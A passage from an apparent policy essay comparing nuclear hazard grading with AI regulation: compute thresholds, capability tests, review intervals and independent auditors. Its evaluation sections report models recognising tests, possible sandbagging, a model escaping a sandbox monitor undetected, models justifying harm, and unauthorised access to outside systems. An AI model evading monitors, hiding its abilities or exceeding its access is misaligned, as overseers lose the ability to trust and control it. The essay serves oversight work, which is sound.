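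Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for misuse, for speeding up AI research and for models that might undermine human control. Regular "early warning" tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before release. For some AI research levels, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use.

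| Law or policy | Stand-in for hazard | What rises with the tier | Who assigns it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, uses | Purpose of the system | Bans, risk management, records, human oversight | Legislators list uses; suppliers classify systems | Yearly review of the list; substantial change to a system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations, or other criteria | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Developer notifies; Commission decides | Request after six months; Commission can move the threshold |
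| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million revenue | Published framework, risk assessments | Developer | New training; each year's revenue |
| OpenAI | Capability, and stage of use | Safeguards, reviews before each stage | Leadership, on internal advice | New model or stage; six-monthly decision on reports |
| Anthropic | Capability, within a wider risk case | Safeguards, depth of argument | Company leadership | Regular risk reports |
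| Google DeepMind | Capability | Security, safety case | Internal review bodies | Regular early-warning tests |

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Computation is a convenient stand-in because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For most language models, a rough formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the values a model learns, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's compute threshold. The developer knows this when it books the hardware, months before anyone can test the finished model. A dispute over the number is also easier to settle than one over whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice, because the hardware and running time leave records. And since large training runs are expensive, a high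 threshold spares small companies and most academics.

Heim and Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only for using computation as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Hooker, by contrast, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models.

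Part of the problem is that training keeps getting more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, two years later. A model with that capability would then be well under the EU's compute threshold. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would need less compute than the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

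A threefold yearly gain is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The estimated halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months, so after two years a capability that first took 10²⁵ operations could take between about 4 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴. The data end in 2023 and the current rate may differ, but even the slow end of the range would put the model below the threshold.

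How a computation threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep using more computation, so its threshold should rise or it will cover models that are no longer among the most advanced. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is about as dangerous two years later, unless defences have improved, and more developers can build one as it becomes cheaper to train. To keep covering that capability, the threshold would have to fall. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, and the EU's power to designate smaller models only helps if the Commission learns about them in time.

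The other difficulty is the computation used to run a model, which SB 53 does not count, though it does count fine-tuning and other later changes. Developers can get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and gave such large set-ups as one reason for its stricter controls during research. A training threshold treats one agent and 10,000 agents running the same model alike, because the training computation is the same.

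Anthropic once dealt with part of this problem in the second version of its policy. It called for a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", which also counts gains in efficiency, had grown fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute tracks capability better than a raw count of computation, but somebody has to estimate the efficiency gains, which removes much of the certainty that made computation attractive.

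### Regulating developers as entities

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They would regulate the largest developers, chosen for example by annual spending on AI research and development, and apply the duties to each company's operations as a whole. A developer would stay regulated even if it trained a more efficient model or shifted computation from training to use. The duties could also cover security, internal research and unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform.

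However, a developer's budget is an even rougher guide to hazard than computation. As dangerous capabilities get cheaper, small developers can reach them without spending enough to be covered, and a large company may do much work that endangers nobody. An entity rule therefore needs a second test to decide which of a company's models get the strictest treatment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two approaches: revenue determines which frontier developers must have a framework, and those developers grade their models under it. But both laws consider revenue only if the developer has a 10²⁶-operation model, so a rich company whose models all stay below that figure falls outside both tiers. A threshold based on research spending would close that gap and also cover well-funded start-ups with no sales.

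## Which parts of nuclear grading carry over to AI

Nuclear grading combines several practices: assessing a facility's hazard, using simple calculations to show that a hazard is low, overseeing each stage of the facility's life, and having someone other than the operator check the result. An AI law could adopt some of these without the others.

Published comparisons of nuclear and AI regulation tend to cover safety cases and the style of rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists nuclear power among the industries in which operators choose how to control their risks and regulators use the safety case to judge whether they have done enough. It leaves open whether this works better than specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which cites the history of nuclear regulation, recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and gradually making them more specific.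 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that level to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on directly. The comparisons below with radioactive inventories, bounding analysis and staged licensing go beyond these papers and are inferences from the nuclear and AI rules.

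### Measuring the hazard

Engineers can calculate a reactor's radioactive inventory before it runs, but nobody can tell from a language model's design whether it will be able to help make a weapon. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide, so the developer learns about particular dangerous abilities by testing the model once it exists.

This difference may matter less than it seems. The IAEA starts by sorting qualitatively into three classes, and capability tests may be good enough for such a coarse sorting. Nuclear figures also depend on assumptions, as the dispute over lung absorption at the Department of Energy (DOE) showed. When a model solves a hard problem in a test without cheating, the tester knows that the model has the ability.

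The bigger difficulty is that a model can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, while plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

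AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave, from capability evaluations, which test what it can do. The 96% finding weakens alignment evaluations most directly. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warns that a model capable of deceiving its testers might appear harmless when tested and act differently after release. But a model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour as a result. Anthropic tried to count the cases in which this awareness affected a model's choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the effect made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or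 by how much.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects a capability test only if the model then holds back. A success still shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean that it lacks the ability or that it hid it. Awareness therefore does little to weaken the evidence for a high tier, but weakens the evidence for a low one more. The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 hid any ability.

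Evaluators can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how it had trained and prepared the model. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But this check relies on the model writing its reasoning down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes AISI's latest tests, in which GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

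A test result should therefore count for more when it raises a tier than when it lowers one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about alignment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Claude Mythos 5 often justified harmful actions by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people affected were simulated. It often acted harmfully even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be hurt. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think the test is a simulation.

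### Showing that the hazard is low

The nearest equivalent in AI to a teaching reactor's worst-case bounding analysis is the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if it or its users tried to. Both arguments are attractive because they do not depend on safeguards working. For a small, old model, the argument from weakness is convincing and takes little work to make, and demanding more would waste experts' time.

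A reactor's inventory of radioactive material puts a physical limit on the harm an accident can do, but nothing similar limits a model to the abilities that testers have found. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to set one (METR, 2026). METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. Its judgment is therefore an informed estimate, which a bounding analysis is supposed to make unnecessary.

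METR relied on the same kind of argument in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

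The argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm stops holding as models improve. A reactor's bounding analysis remains valid for decades if nobody adds fuel or changes the experiments, and operating limits are meant to prevent those changes. AI developers, however, aim to make each new model more capable. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

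METR's reviews of a different danger, AI that automates research, show how quickly the margin can shrink. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models was very low because the evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. But it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, and some of the better evidence had appeared only after the model's release. In its November review of the models of mid-July, METR still agreed that the risk was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

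Once a model is no longer too weak to cause serious harm, its developer has to rely on safeguards, which are also getting harder to trust. In one AISI test, reported by 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked its actions but not its reasoning. It escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI had switched off the model's usual safeguards, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal.

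Regulators could still allow arguments from weakness if they required each one to state when it expires. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it extended its argument to future models only within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. This limit resembles the nuclear rule that an operator must revise the safety analysis report before installing a device the report does not cover.

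### How often to reassess a tier

METR's time horizons give a rough sense of how long an argument from weakness might last. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon after t months would be

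H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/3.6)

where H₀ is the horizon today. It would grow about 3.2 times in six months and tenfold in a year. A company that reviews its tiers every six months, as OpenAI does when it decides whether to update its reports, could therefore miss more than a tripling. To keep the growth between reviews to a single doubling, it would have to review them every 3.6 months.

The right interval also depends on how far the best models are from the threshold. If they would need a horizon m times longer to reach it, the time left is

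t = 3.6 × log₂(m)

The best public models can now complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Suppose a developer argues that causing a catastrophe would take 160 hours of skilled work, about a month. The best models are then short by a factor of 5.9, and new ones would close the gap in about nine months. The real margin is smaller, because models will sometimes complete tasks much longer than those they complete half the time.

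Several critics doubt that the trend can be relied on this heavily. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say how large an improvement is. Horizons may also be far shorter in ordinary work. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June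 to October than the extrapolations implied.

These objections make the nine-month figure unreliable but do not justify yearly reviews. If horizons doubled half as fast, the gap in the example would close in about 18 months, and a developer would still want to check well before then. Growth could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

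A software trend is also the wrong basis for scheduling reviews of some tiers. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work. A tier for biological weapons therefore needs its own tests. A finished model also doesn't improve by itself, since most of the growth comes from new models. Developers should therefore reassess a tier whenever they train a new model or give an old one better tools, with scheduled reviews as a backstop.

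### Before and after release

The IAEA method covers a reactor's whole life, but some AI duties, such as California's transparency report, begin only at release. OpenAI's staged reviews are closer to the IAEA method, although OpenAI imposes them on itself.

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for starting earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real outside systems on four occasions. AISI acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had an incident in its own testing, one of several across the sector.

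A duty that starts at release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents. They also reveal a problem that reactor designers mostly avoid. A new reactor's operators calculate its radioactive inventory and likely behaviour before they start it, then raise its power in steps. AI evaluators test a model because they do not yet know what it can do, so they have to choose precautions before they have the results. It is sensible to give an untested model a provisional tier at least as high as its strongest relative's, and to lower it only after testing. After its incident, AISI put its riskiest cyber tests in what nuclear regulators would call a higher grade, pausing them until it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design.

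Oversight also has to continue after release, because users find abilities that testers missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls for moving the main effort of control from pre-release tests to staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is possible when a model runs on its developer's computers, but much harder when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. Nobody can then recall every copy, whereas the owner of a reactor can dismantle it.

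### Who checks the tier

A nuclear regulator reviews the operator's safety analysis and can refuse a licence. Even a good grading method needs this check, because operators usually save money when their facility gets a lower grade. AI developers have the same incentive, and under California's and New York's laws they determine their own tier.

Outside reviewers have begun to fill the gap, but the companies set the terms. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Nuclear operators also have secrets, but an operator that withheld the main evidence from its regulator would not expect a licence. The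 public has to rely on METR's account of the redacted evidence.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators such as METR with access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses these ties and the office space it shares with staff from AI laboratories. But its reviews have been openly critical, so its lack of authority looks like a more serious problem than its ties. The European Commission's power to decide whether a model poses systemic risk is closer to the nuclear arrangement.

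An AI inspector with full legal authority would still have to work out what counts as a passing result. Nuclear inspectors can compare a reactor with established engineering standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing and verifying AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

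### New designs, copies and crowds

Nuclear regulators give unproven technology extra scrutiny, whatever its size. This principle carries over easily to AI, where the lack of settled methods is a reason to apply it. But it hardly distinguishes one frontier model from another, since all of them are new. A type of reactor fuel can build up a record over decades, but AI developers often replace a model within months, before anyone has much experience with it. Novelty would be more useful for comparing changes to models. A slightly larger version of a familiar model might need less scrutiny than one with a new training method or a new kind of memory.

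Copying has no close nuclear equivalent. A reactor licence covers one machine in one place, and a second reactor takes years to build, while a developer can start a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon. Nuclear rules do add up all the radioactive material in a building, so a regulator might try to count copies in the same way. But abilities do not add up like curies. If each copy has a chance p of completing a harmful task and n copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

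P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds is about 63%. The true figure would probably be lower because copies share the same weaknesses, but it could be higher because they can divide up the work and learn from each other. Testing a single copy cannot show how a group will perform, so the tier has to cover the largest group of agents that the developer or its customers will run.

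The nuclear approach to modifications partly carries over to AI. A developer could classify new tools or further training much as a research reactor's operator classifies new experiments. But once outsiders can download a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, no single operator is responsible for the changes. The model's original tier would then have to reflect its hazard after such changes, with no credit for safeguards that users can remove.

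### The case for proportionate rules

Despite these gaps, every alternative seems to need some form of grading. A law that required a full safety case for every AI system would overwhelm regulators with reports on systems like spam filters, while one that required only what a spam filter needs would do almost nothing about the most capable models. Even a licensing law has to define which systems need a licence, and that definition is a tier boundary. Few people can test frontier models, and the time they spend on harmless systems leaves them less for dangerous ones.

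Grading can also work when hazards are uncertain. A regulator does not need to know a model's exact hazard to decide that it deserves more attention than a model a hundred times smaller. If the boundaries between grades prove wrong, the regulator can move them, provided it finds the mistake in time and the harm is not permanent.

### The case for a floor, or for prior approval

The best argument for a common floor of duties starts from that last condition. Because the regulator misjudged the hazard at Tokaimura, the plant also lacked the alarm that would have exposed the mistake. AI laws can repeat this error when they place almost no duties on developers of models below a threshold, because nobody then has to look for evidence that the threshold is wrong. A floor might require every developer of general-purpose models to list the ways its system could cause serious harm, protect the model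 from theft, report serious incidents and answer a regulator's questions. The amount of work could still vary, and a small developer's list might fill only a page.

Such a floor fits the graded approach, given the IAEA's rule against waiving requirements for research reactors. An AI law that removes all duties below a compute threshold looks more like an exemption than a low grade. The main objection to a floor is cost, especially for academics and volunteers who share models freely. Legislators could address this by exempting the weakest models, as the IAEA allows for activities with the lowest radiation risks.

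Nuclear grading takes place inside a licensing system, so even the teaching reactor needs authorisation before it starts. An AI law that copied the tiers but not the licence would save developers work without letting a regulator stop them. There is a strong argument for requiring permission before the danger arises, because a model's hazard is uncertain until somebody tests it and some harms could be irreversible. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a version of this for a hypothetical single project to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before crossing each of a series of preset thresholds, and the board might tolerate less risk where a loss of control could not be reversed.

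The same paper concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of its time. A regulator who demanded one would have to refuse every such model or approve some on weak evidence. Refusal would keep useful models from people if the models were safe, and developers in other countries might continue anyway. Approval on weak evidence might be worse than none, because it would give a dangerous model an official endorsement. Supporters of prior approval can reply that a developer should wait until someone can show that its model is safe enough. Nuclear regulators already apply that rule to a reactor whose operator cannot complete its safety analysis.
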